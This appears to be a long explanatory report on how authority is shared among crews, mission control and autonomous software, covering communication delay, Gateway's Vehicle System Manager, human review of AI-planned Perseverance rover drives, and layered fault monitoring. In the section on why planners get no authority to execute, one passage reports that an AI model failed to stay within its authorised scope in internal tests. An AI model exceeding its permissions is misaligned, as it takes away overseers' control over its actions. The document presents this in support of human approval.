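Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (2023), examined real emergencies on Apollo flights and the ISS and asked how each would have gone with a longer delay. They concluded that mission control loses its abilities in a rough order:

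| Round-trip delay | What moves from the ground to the crew | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Very little: the ground commands the vehicle and can step in at once | ISS practice |
| About 3 seconds | Piloting and other work that needs direct feel | Apollo practice |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Catching mistakes while the crew carries out a task | Notional |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Some time-critical decisions | Notional |
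| About 10 minutes | Running the vehicle from moment to moment and responding to unexpected faults | Notional |

Every effect listed for delays longer than three seconds is labelled "notional" because no crewed mission has ever operated with such a delay. Designers should treat those rows as estimates of the order in which abilities are lost, and should not base a handover on the exact number of seconds.

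Crews will first face the shortest of the notional communication delays, on new missions to the Moon, where Parisi and colleagues expect 5 to 14 seconds. Apollo's delay was about three seconds. The increase comes from NASA's Deep Space Network, the antenna system that relays messages.

A communication delay of a few seconds can sometimes matter a lot. During Apollo 16, mission control saw on video that an astronaut had loose straps on his tool harness and told his colleague to secure them before they snagged. A little later, it stopped the crew from doing something that would have brought more dust into the cabin. If signals had taken six seconds each way, the warning about the dust could have arrived too late. Neither mistake would have killed anyone, but Parisi and colleagues suggest that many small mistakes could add up over a long stay.

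Apollo 13 was far more serious. After an explosion crippled the main spacecraft, the crew had to start up the lunar module as a lifeboat and transfer navigation data to it. Mission control believed that one of the main craft's fuel cells would last only another 18 minutes, and the usual transfer procedure took about 20. Controllers shortened the procedure as they went along, reading steps aloud while the three astronauts repeated them back and asked questions. If that had taken 50 exchanges, a 14-second delay on each would have used up nearly 12 of the 18 minutes. A crew far enough away to face that delay would need a shorter procedure already on board, or software that could produce one.

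These replays are paper exercises, and the team looked for incidents that depended on quick help from the ground. They show how a short delay could keep mission control from helping in time, but not how often this would happen. Earlier experiments had delayed messages between crews and controllers, but few had tested lunar delays or faults this urgent.

### The 2013 cooling-loop failure

In December 2013, one of the two loops that carry heat away from the ISS became too cold, and its pump shut down automatically. The second loop could not cool everything, so important equipment would have overheated if the first had stayed off.

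A flight controller on the ground began restarting the pump while the astronauts carried on with their normal work. Other controllers chose which systems to turn off and which to move to backup cooling. After half an hour they realised that the loop was still too cold, even though the pump was running and they had commanded a valve to bypass the cooling completely. They began testing the valve, and engineers searched manufacturing and historical records that existed only on the ground. Four shifts of operators and engineers investigated around the clock for 12 days, and astronauts finally had to go outside to replace the pump module.

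Parisi and colleagues replayed the first two hours for a crew of four on the way to Mars, with messages taking 20 minutes each way. The crew would face about 30 alarms at once. One astronaut would restart the pump while a second checked each step, as controllers do on the ground. The other two would decide what to turn off. When the loop kept getting colder, someone would also have to test the valve by hand. Mission control could still analyse and plan, but its engineers would not risk sending commands without knowing the vehicle's current state.

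The time-budget rule assigns this failure to the crew, but they may not be able to handle it. Parisi and colleagues describe the workload as overwhelming. At any moment, over 80 experts on the ground support an ISS crew, and the Mars astronauts would have neither their help nor their records. A crew given authority therefore also needs the data, the training, and enough automation to deal with the 30 alarms while they look for the cause.

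The case is also a reason not to rely on automatic recovery alone. A script could have restarted the pump, but restarting it did not solve the problem. People had to notice that the temperature was still wrong and consider causes outside the procedure.

### The Gateway Vehicle System Manager

NASA designed software for the Gateway lunar station that would take over part of this work, both alongside a crew and during the long periods without one. Its top-level program is the Vehicle System Manager (VSM). Anderson and Badger (2024), in *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration*, list the VSM's four functions: carrying out the mission timeline, allocating resources such as power, managing faults, and controlling the vehicle's overall operation.

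*Gateway at the Crossroads of Sustainable Lunar Exploration* (Anderson, Fuller and Olansen, 2023) explains that VSM coordinates the modules, while each module's own software directly controls its pumps, valves and other equipment, and handles faults at the lowest practical level. This let each supplier keep much of its existing software. It also fits the time available, because modules can respond locally to fast faults while slower decisions wait for information from the whole station.

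Badger, Strawser and Claunch give an example of how such a hierarchy works in *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control* (2019). A circuit trips, cutting power to an air monitor and some experiments. The power software detects the trip, but the life-support software detects only that the monitor has stopped responding, which could mean that it is broken or has lost power. Both report to the program that manages the whole habitat module. With both reports, that program can make the life-support software wait while the power software tries to restore the circuit.

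If a faulty experiment tripped the circuit by drawing too much current, resetting the circuit will fail, and the habitat program has to turn off the experiment before ordering another reset. If the trouble started in the module that generates the power, the problem goes up to VSM, because no program below it covers both modules. At each level, the software needs information only about its own equipment and what that equipment depends on. An overseer can therefore trace a decision upwards to the first program that had enough information to make it.

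The weakness of a hierarchy is that passing reports upwards takes time. Anderson, Fuller and Olansen discuss refuelling, in which a fault in one module may call for an immediate response in another. They propose a direct data link between the modules, so that neither has to wait for VSM to process the information.

NASA tried this division of labour on the ground in the simulated habitat eclipse described earlier. Aaseng, Frank and colleagues report in *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2018) that an early version of VSM sent the power controller a schedule, including the order in which to drop equipment if power ran short. Because these priorities were set in advance, the controller could respond to a fault without consulting VSM. It rerouted the power, dropped the least important equipment if necessary, and only then informed VSM.

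A later prototype, described by Aaseng, Do and colleagues in *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (2023), also had to replan a mission. The mission included an engine burn that would take 4 minutes on the main engine or an hour on the backup engines. Heating the backups starts 90 minutes before ignition, so the plan heats them even when the main engine is healthy, to keep both options open until the last moment. If faults disable the main engine and up to three recovery attempts fail, the software switches to the backups and reschedules the experiments that follow. If it can't satisfy two scheduling preferences at once, it follows the order of importance its users set.

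The prototype handled every version of this failure in the tests. But its engineers had defined only four possible faults, and its model ensured that the test results always pointed to one of them. Controllers working on the ISS cooling loop could not be certain that their results would point to a known fault.

VSM's authority was also meant to vary. *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023) describes a range from full autonomy, with no crew and little ground monitoring, to an advisory role when astronauts are aboard and mission control is watching. According to Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026), people on the ground would write and validate the station's timelines before sending them up. Badger, Strawser and Claunch recommend that such an "autonomy dial" affect only commands and actions. The software would keep analysing data and planning at every setting, so a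 crew that had taken control would still have the software's diagnosis.

At launch, VSM would have offered full fault management but only as much planning as safety required. The final version was supposed to meet the 21-day requirement, even with faults. Gateway's engineers chose that length to resemble a communication outage on a Mars mission. However, one important function, navigation, initially fell short of the requirement because it needed regular updates from Earth to maintain the station's orbit.

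### What the pause of Gateway means for VSM

On 24 March 2026, NASA announced that it was pausing Gateway indefinitely to concentrate on a base on the Moon's surface (The Planetary Society, *'Ignition'*, 2026). At a flight-software workshop that had opened the day before, Ohi, Aaseng and colleagues were presenting how Gateway's Vehicle Systems Manager (VSM) responds to a loss of contact with Earth (*Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager*, 2026).

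In April, NASA ordered work to stop on HALO, the habitat module that was to carry two of the three computers running VSM. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) estimates that the station would not have been operating before 2032 even if work had continued, partly because of corrosion throughout HALO's main structure.

NASA has found other uses for Gateway's hardware. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) describes three missions that will use HALO's technology on the lunar surface and test autonomy, among other things. The module meant to supply Gateway's power and propulsion will go to Mars instead, according to Moon Monday's *Ignition, not yet liftoff, of NASA’s ambitious Artemis Moonbase plan*.

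Parts of VSM could be useful at a lunar base, which will also have modules from different suppliers and periods without a crew. But its fault models describe Gateway's equipment, so engineers would have to rebuild them for other equipment. The 21-day figure is still a design goal that no one has demonstrated on a crewed station, so it is not evidence that a habitat can run itself for three weeks.

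### Legal and technical duties

Designers cannot always assign authority by calculation alone, because several sets of rules require a person to have some control and others require the machine to operate without one.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

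The article's direct reach is limited because the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, which are to take the Act's requirements into account, and its list of high-risk uses does not mention spacecraft. The article is still a useful checklist for a habitat, provided that any life-support system with a stop button also has a backup air supply.

NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft give authority to both the machine and the crew. One rule, explained in NASA's *HR-39*, requires autonomous operation of every function whose loss would be catastrophic. "Autonomous" here means independent of Earth, so an astronaut turning a valve would meet the definition. Under the guidance, however, the ship must also be able to make itself safe if the crew is absent or incapacitated. NASA's human-rating requirements also call for the crew to be able to override higher-level automation, such as an automatic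 abort, provided that the override would not itself cause a catastrophe.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers level 3 systems that drive a car in its lane on a motorway. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system normally waits at least ten seconds after the request before starting a manoeuvre to stop the car, though a severe failure can justify starting earlier. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the system has to drive safely for that distance after the request. The UN forum for vehicle rules set June 2026 as its target for adopting a wider regulation that would also cover vehicles without a driver.

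Ships give a remote operator more time to act. Two ships three nautical miles apart, approaching each other at 15 knots each, will meet in six minutes. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has worked from the principle that a human master remains responsible for every ship, however autonomous. The master may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. The IMO's 2025 timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from January 2032, so the code does not yet bind shipowners. Drafts can change before adoption, so designers working to either UN timetable should confirm which text is current.

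### Crew authority or automatic action

The best argument for crew authority is that people can use evidence the software lacks, as they did with the false ammonia alarm of 2015. VSM would have had a similar limitation, because its fault model would omit any fault that no supplier thought of. The model combines what each module's supplier knows about possible faults and how they spread. An override also protects the crew if the software is wrong.

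Automatic action is better whenever people are too slow, too busy or absent. A hole of 10 square centimetres leaves three minutes in the 100-cubic-metre cabin, which may not be enough to wake somebody and explain the problem. Some hazards also weaken the people who must respond. Lack of oxygen, for example, impairs judgement, so the crew takes longer to decide as the time left to act shrinks. A plan that relies on the crew's decision should assume that they will be sleepy, short of oxygen and therefore slow.

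The disagreement is largely about how much harm a wrong action would do. In 2015, stopping the ventilation for a false alarm disrupted the crew's day, while leaving it running during a real leak could have killed them, so it made sense for the software to act at once and for people to investigate afterwards. Closing a hatch automatically is harder to justify, because it could trap somebody on the side losing air. Designers could let the software close the ventilation valves and sound the alarm, and leave the hatch to the crew.

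Software should therefore have authority over quick actions that people can undo, and the crew over actions they cannot undo, as long as there is time to ask. The difficult cases are both urgent and irreversible. For these, changing the habitat is often better than arguing about who should decide. Doubling the cabin's volume doubles the time before a given hole becomes dangerous, and a hatch that people can open from either side is safer to close automatically. If neither change is possible, people have to authorise the action in advance.

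Pre-authorising an action is still a human decision, but the people who make it know less about the situation than an overseer would at the time. For example, they may set the power priorities for an empty station and not foresee that a visiting astronaut will be sleeping beside the lowest-priority equipment. The crew and mission control should therefore review pre-authorised actions whenever people arrive or leave, or the equipment changes.

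When software has adjustable autonomy, it would be dangerous to reduce all of it to an advisory role just because astronauts are on board, since they may be asleep for a third of the day. If a failure could do serious harm before a sleeping crew member could wake, understand it and act, any automatic response to it should stay on at every autonomy setting.

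## Reviewing an AI's plan before it is carried out

People on Earth have full authority over a Mars rover but can hardly exercise it while the rover is moving. In December 2025 a signal took about 20 minutes to reach Mars. If mission control had approved the 246-metre drive of 10 December ten metres at a time, the 25 exchanges would have added nearly 17 hours of waiting to a two-and-a-half-hour drive. Mission teams therefore approve a whole plan at once, and each plan usually covers one to three days.

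Reviewing the whole plan also reveals problems that don't appear in any single step. In 2022 the team behind NASA's Perseverance rover had to choose between a 2.4 km route across a field of sand ripples and a 4.8 km route around it. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) explain in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that the planners expected the rover to cover 200 to 250 metres a day on the long route, but less than 50 metres on many days of the short one. At those rates the long route would take 19 to 24 days of driving, while the short one would take 48 if the rover covered 50 metres every day. Someone approving ten metres at a time might not have discovered that the short route was slower until the rover was among the ripples.

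### What a reviewable plan contains

A bare list of commands is hard to review, because a reviewer can't tell from it when the commands would stop making sense. A plan needs six parts, shown here for a rover drive and for a repair in a habitat:

| Part | Rover drive | New filter for the carbon dioxide remover |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the last waypoint | Fit the filter and restart the machine |
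| Steps | Waypoints in order | Switch off, change filter, restart (two hours) |
| Assumptions | Firm soil, position known to a few metres | Four people aboard, carbon dioxide at 1 mmHg |
| Limits | Permitted zones, maximum tilt | Carbon dioxide below 2.5 mmHg |
| Stop conditions | Too much wheel slip, no safe path | Gas reaches the limit, or two sensors disagree |
| Expiry | The Sun gets too low for the cameras | Work has not begun by 14:00 |

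Suppose the repair takes place in the 100-cubic-metre cabin described earlier, where four people add about 0.7 mmHg of carbon dioxide an hour. After two hours the gas will be at 2.4 mmHg, just under the limit. If two visitors come aboard first, the gas will rise by 1.05 mmHg an hour and reach the limit after about 86 minutes, perhaps with the filter half changed. The approval then no longer holds, even though every command is still valid, and people or software can notice this only because the plan states how many people it assumes.

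The reviewer should also check that the crew can act on the stop condition at every step. For example, nobody can restart the remover between taking out the old filter and installing the new one.

Some plans deliberately leave choices open. Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has used software called On Board Planner, which adjusts the day's schedule to actual conditions and to how long each activity takes, according to Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%. The people who approve such a plan cannot review every possible schedule, so they have to check the rules that all schedules must satisfy.

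### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove along routes planned with Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, and Anthropic have each published an account. The two accounts are broadly consistent but differ in some details.

According to JPL, the AI used orbital images from the HiRISE camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and slope data from digital elevation models, which map the terrain's height. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

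According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that NASA developed for earlier rovers. Software had already been generating rover commands for years. Rankin and colleagues describe how human planners draw a route in a graphical tool, which turns the drawing into commands. Claude took over the drawing, which is the part that requires judgement about terrain.

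The engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a detailed simulation of this rover. Both accounts say the check covered more than 500,000 variables, but they differ on its purpose. JPL says it ensured the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The difference matters because a plan to drive into deep sand could pass a compatibility check. The number of variables also does not show how accurately a simulation represents soil.

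Anthropic is the only source for what the reviewers changed, and it calls the edits minor. In one place the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The engineers had images taken from the ground, which Claude did not have, and these showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. Orbital maps of Mars typically have a resolution of 30 to 60 cm per pixel, so a ripple one metre across covers only two or three pixels.

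Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, according to JPL. JPL says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", but NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that the mission's drivers planned the first stretch on 10 December themselves, using the rover's images of the ground ahead. Drivers normally do this for up to 30 metres, because the rover's latest images show nearby ground better than orbital images do.

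Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate using Claude this way will halve route-planning time, but this is a forecast, and Anthropic sells the model. Two drives are also too few to show how reliable the method is, since a process that failed half the time would still complete two drives in a row a quarter of the time. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) still described AI route preparation as something NASA was testing.

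### What the rover decided on the way

Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) credits the AI model with executing the drives as well as planning them. In NASA's account, the model, Claude, set the waypoints, but the rover's own navigation software, AutoNav, chose the path to each one.

AutoNav builds a height map from pairs of camera images. According to *MLNav* (2022), a simulation study, the software plans about 6 metres ahead and considers 1,694 possible paths at each step. It ranks the paths by preference, then tests them with a program called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) explains that ACE estimates the rover's ground clearance, tilt and suspension angles along a path, and accepts the path only if all of them stay within preset ranges.

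Human planners limit where AutoNav can look for a path. On 10 December, it could choose routes only inside "keep-in zones", which NASA's map of the drive shows as boxes. Planners can also mark keep-out zones. After a drive, they can replay the options the software evaluated and see why it chose one, as JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows for 10 December.

The share of the rover's driving that counts as autonomous depends on the definition. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. By distance, however, it drove 75% in the mode in which it steers itself around obstacles, and 23% in a mode in which it only follows the path sent from Earth.

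### What a review can and cannot catch

Software can reliably check a plan against written rules. It can find a waypoint inside a keep-out zone, a slope steeper than the limit, or a drive that would take longer than the time available. Rankin and colleagues' tools calculate how long a drive will take and check that its command sequences are consistent with each other. People are better than software at recognising hazards they have met before, such as the ripples beside the corridor.

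Neither kind of check helps much if the ground behaves differently from how it looks. Pictures of the surface could not have shown Spirit's drivers the loose sand that trapped their rover in 2009. Months of attempts to free it failed, and it eventually lost power.

Fifteen years later, the same kind of surprise delayed Perseverance. In autumn 2024 the rover began to climb out of Jezero Crater up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. Maimone and colleagues write that the planners had considered the slope simple because it was only moderately steep and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil turned out to be much looser, and the wheels got very little grip.

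Engineers measure this as slip, the share of the wheels' movement that does not move the rover:

slip = |distance by wheel rotation − distance by camera| / distance by wheel rotation

This formula is for driving in a straight line. The camera distance comes from visual odometry, which tracks features in successive images. At another sandy site, Perseverance's slip exceeded 94%, so ten metres of wheel rotation moved it less than 60 centimetres.

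AutoNav cannot predict slip because it uses only the shape of the ground. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict slip from images, using 45 km of Perseverance's driving. Those records contained few large slips for the network to learn from, so the researchers had the software treat ground as risky if the network predicted high slip or if its prediction was very uncertain. In tests on Martian data, the resulting risk score separated difficult from easy ground fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.874 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They also tried the method on a full-scale rover on Earth. The method could still fail on a slope that looks firm but isn't.

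A better soil simulation would help, but the values it takes from tests on Earth may be wrong. The review *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) cites experiments on aircraft flights that briefly reproduce reduced gravity. Wheels had less traction and sank further than in ground tests with the same wheel load.

Since reviewers can't rule out bad soil, they have to make sure the rover will stop before it gets stuck. This worked in 2024, when the rover repeatedly halted because its slip had passed the limit. The drivers tried going backwards and across the slope until they reached firmer ground near some exposed rocks.

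Reviewers sometimes have to relax a stop condition, and a later part of the same climb shows how to do so carefully. The ground was so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, which ended two drives early. For the third, the planners switched off the standard protection and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because, according to its design specifications, the rover can still free itself after turning its wheels that far without moving forward. They also had evidence from the previous drives that the ground was firm, and a reviewer could check both reasons.

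### Why a good planner gets no authority to execute

An AI model that plans routes as well as an experienced driver should still need a person's approval to carry them out. The model may lack information that somebody else has, as Claude did in the corridor. It also cannot be held accountable if the rover is lost, and a mistake in its reasoning is likely to affect its judgement of its own plan. Anthropic says that Claude critiqued and revised its waypoints, but the drivers still found something to change.

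A model's skill at planning is also weak evidence of its skill at control. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested whether four general-purpose AI models could steer a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of traffic cones. The car could keep moving while a model was computing its next command. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. One of the models that failed was Claude Fable 5.1, released nine months after the Mars drives.

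Even a very capable model can exceed its permissions. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Engineers can build the separation into the equipment by giving the planning software no means of transmitting the file it produces. A person approves that exact file, and a different program sends it only if the file is unchanged and the approval has not expired. Wang and colleagues add that designers must specify who can approve a plan, who can cancel it, and what the machine may do if a distant operator's help comes too late.

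Perseverance's team divides authority in a similar way. At the start of each planning shift, an analyst reviews the rover's latest data and decides whether it is safe to keep driving. The only "no-go" of the 2022 campaign came after a software bug had reset the rover mid-drive, and the rover would have had to wait however good its planned route was.

The same principle can work inside the navigation software. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) proposes using a learned model to rank AutoNav's candidate paths, while the ACE safety check still has to pass any path before the rover can take it. A bad ranking could therefore waste time but could not get an unsafe path approved. In the paper's simulations of difficult terrain, the learned ranking led to a 65% drop in how often the rover had to keep searching because all its preferred paths had failed the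 check.

### Approval without scrutiny

Plan review fails mainly when people approve plans without really examining them. After fifty good plans, a reviewer has little reason to expect the next to be bad, and people already tend to trust automated output (automation bias). An AI planner can make this worse by producing plans faster than people can study them. Reviewers handed a finished route also may not get to know the terrain the way drivers do when they draw the route themselves. Anthropic lists less time spent training operators as a benefit of its system, but those operators would have to notice the system's mistakes.

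One remedy is an independent check, but it only helps if its mistakes can differ from the planner's. If the planner and the checker each miss 10% of hazards, and their misses are unrelated, about 1% will get past both. If both rely on the same orbital images, neither will find a hazard that those images do not show. The best evidence from the Mars drives is the corridor, where the reviewers improved the route because they had different images from the planner. This is a single case, and the planner's developer reported it.

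Running the same calculation twice is a weaker check. Perseverance can now work out its position by matching its images to an orbital map, but the processor it uses for this has faulty memory. Maimone and colleagues explain that the rover accepts a position only when two runs agree, normally to within 10 cm. On 2 February 2026, the first run failed and the next two gave identical answers. Repeating the calculation protects against random memory errors, but not against an error in the map, which would affect every run equally.

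To test reviewers, someone can add a deliberate mistake to some plans, such as a waypoint on ripples visible only from the ground, and record how often the reviewers find it. If a reviewer finds 12 out of 20 mistakes, the estimated catch rate is 60%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The transmitting program must be unable to send the plans with planted mistakes.

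Planting errors in an AI's plans might keep reviewers more alert by making mistakes less rare. Research on visual search gives this idea some support. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. However, the experiment did not test planted errors as a remedy, and a drive plan is very different from a picture of a suitcase.

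More direct evidence supports limits on plan length. A rover's estimate of its position gets worse as it drives. Suppose the error can grow to 2% of the distance driven, and a rover 3 metres wide has to pass between two keep-out zones 20 metres apart. After 200 metres, it might be 4 metres off in either direction, which leaves a usable gap of 12 metres. After 470 metres, it might be 9.4 metres off in either direction, which leaves only 1.2 metres, so the rover cannot be sure of getting through.

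On the third day of a weekend plan in 2022, the Perseverance rover stopped after 470 metres because its position was so uncertain that no path was sure to avoid the keep-out zones around two craters. The planners had expected this. A few weeks later, it drove 700 metres over three days, with planners extending the route each day without knowing exactly where it was.

A fixed limit in metres is therefore cruder than a limit on accumulated uncertainty, which can allow long drives across open ground and short ones between craters. Similarly, a habitat's plan might expire when the gap between the predicted and measured battery charge gets too wide. Either kind of limit adds to reviewers' work. Halving the length of plans doubles the number that people have to approve, and a tired team may examine each one less carefully.

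## Monitoring when the picture of the environment may be wrong

Once an approved plan is running, overseers use monitoring to find out when one of its assumptions stops being true. Designers usually build monitoring in layers, from simple limits to neural networks. The more complex layers can catch problems that the simple ones miss, but they rely more on someone's idea of what is normal, which may be wrong.

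### Limits and trends

The simplest monitor compares one measurement with a fixed limit. On the ISS, an alarm sounds when cabin pressure falls below a set value. Anyone can check such a rule, and it works whatever the cause of the pressure drop. However, it detects a slow leak late and doesn't show how much time is left.

A trend monitor uses the rate of change. Tobias and McMillan (2023), in *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions*, explain that the station's alarm for fast leaks has two conditions. The pressure must be falling faster than a set rate, and it must already have dropped by a set amount. Requiring both makes it less likely that a brief flicker in a sensor will set off the alarm. The rate also gives the time left:

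time left = (P/R) × ln(P/Pₘᵢₙ)

where P is the present pressure, R the rate at which it is falling and Pₘᵢₙ the lowest acceptable pressure, which is 490 mmHg on the ISS. If the pressure is 760 mmHg and falling by 2 mmHg a minute, the crew have about 167 minutes. Astronauts learn to work this out with a handheld gauge and a watch, and they give up the search for the leak when ten minutes remain.

Both kinds of monitor can miss a problem that an automatic controller is compensating for. Suppose a habitat leaks half a kilogram of air a day, and its pressure controller replaces the loss from a 50 kg tank. The pressure will look normal for 100 days, then start to fall once the tank is empty. The level in the tank would have shown the leak from the start. The ISS software stops adding gas to the cabin during a leak emergency so that the crew can measure the true leak rate.

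### Comparing measurements with a prediction

A residual is the difference between a measurement and a model's prediction of it. Take the 100-cubic-metre cabin described earlier, where four people add 0.7 mmHg of carbon dioxide an hour. Suppose the remover takes out 35% of the present level per hour, which holds the gas steady at 2 mmHg. Two astronauts then leave for a six-hour spacewalk. With half as many people breathing, the model predicts that the gas will fall towards 1 mmHg:

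p(t) = 1 + e^(−0.35t)

where t is the time in hours. But just as they leave, the remover loses half its capacity. The weakened machine now removes exactly as much gas as the two remaining people produce, so the level does not move.

| Hours after the fault | Predicted (mmHg) | Measured (mmHg) | Residual (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 0.65 |

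The level is well below NASA's limit of 3 mmHg and has no trend, so the simpler monitors don't raise an alarm. If the sensor's readings usually scatter by about 0.1 mmHg, a residual monitor could report the problem after an hour. The fixed limit would not trigger an alarm until about four hours after the astronauts came back, ten hours after the fault.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up smaller residuals over time. It subtracts an allowance for noise from each new residual, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. With an allowance of 0.05 mmHg and an alarm threshold of 0.5 mmHg, a steady residual of 0.1 mmHg sets off the alarm on the tenth reading, although no single reading looks unusual.

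The standard version of CUSUM requires engineers to know what the new conditions will look like, which they often don't in unfamiliar surroundings. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures how much detection worsens without that knowledge. The average time its detector took to report a change rose from 8.2 to 12.4 time steps, and its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.895. The false alarm rate stayed stable because it depends on the model of normal conditions.

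### From a mismatch to a cause

A residual shows that the measurement and the model disagree, but not which of them is wrong. In the cabin, the main sensor would also read 2.0 mmHg if it had stuck at that value when the astronauts left. It would read the same if everything were working but the two people inside were exercising, and breathing out twice as much carbon dioxide as the model assumes. Other measurements can separate the three explanations. After three hours they would be:

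| Explanation | Main sensor | Second sensor | Gas removed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard: remover at half capacity | 2.0 mmHg | 2.0 mmHg | 0.35 mmHg |
| Broken sensor: main sensor stuck | 2.0 mmHg | 1.35 mmHg | 0.47 mmHg |
| Wrong model: crew exercising | 2.0 mmHg | 2.0 mmHg | 0.70 mmHg |

Fault-diagnosis software often relies on a table of this kind, called a dependency matrix, which lists the test results that each fault would produce. Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues use one for a simulated lunar habitat in *HabSim-HMS*. They also give each subsystem its own fault detector, because as a habitat grows more complex, the links between faults and effects become too numerous for a single program to handle.

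A dependency matrix cannot identify a fault that it does not include. It can also mislead if two measurements that look independent share a weakness. For example, if both carbon dioxide sensors send their readings through the same faulty data unit, the readings may agree and both be wrong.

A second measurement helps the ISS smoke detectors guard against a sensor fault, but not against dust. Each detector shines a laser through the air. One light sensor measures how much the beam dims, and another measures how much light scatters off particles, so a fault in the first sensor alone should not cause a false alarm. Dust can still cause one because it both dims and scatters light. In the days before the ammonia alarm of January 2015, dust from the crew's work set off several smoke alarms on the station.

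### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Nobody can write a sensible limit for every pixel in a camera image, so developers train software to detect when an input is unfamiliar or when another program is likely to make an error on it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check, using an aircraft's runway-detection software as its example.

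One kind of monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside its operating envelope, using conditions such as weather, position and speed. It can miss errors that the vision software makes in permitted conditions. An out-of-distribution monitor compares the image with the software's training data, and might flag strange lighting or an object absent from that data. Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, because software can misread a familiar scene and handle an unfamiliar one correctly.

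A third kind, the out-of-model-scope monitor, is meant to predict whether the particular software it monitors is about to fail. It may examine the software's internal activity or check for suspicious output, such as an object that vanishes between frames. A mistake that stays the same from frame to frame is harder to catch by comparing frames. Dario and colleagues recommend combining all three kinds of monitor.

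In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) monitored a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a neural network that had learned in simulation how the robot's joints and motion sensors normally behave. The network estimated 50 times a second how improbable each new reading was. The system raised an alarm if any single reading, or the average of them all, went far outside the range recorded during normal operation.

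In simulation, with the threshold set so that 0.5% of normal runs caused a false alarm, the detector caught 67% to 75% of the problems, depending on the task. The best of the older methods caught 30% to 44%. On the real robot, the researchers deliberately introduced a problem, such as a collision, an extra load or a motor failure, in 63 runs. The detector caught 89% of these and missed about seven. There were only 15 normal runs, too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because even no false alarms in 15 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 18%.

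Munn and colleagues found that checking each reading separately worked better than averaging them, because a problem often affected only a few of the robot's measurements. An overseer who watches a single health score for a whole habitat could miss a local fault for the same reason. The researchers also had a language model suggest the cause of each failure afterwards, for a person to review. The model chose the correct one of 21 categories in 75% of a difficult subset of cases, which is useful for an investigation but too unreliable to trigger a repair.

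*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) reports results for a detector of unfamiliar situations on autonomous ships and mobile robots. In its best results, the detector wrongly flagged 4% of normal situations on the ships and 6% on the robots when its threshold was set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. At these rates, a monitor that checks every second would still raise many false alarms.

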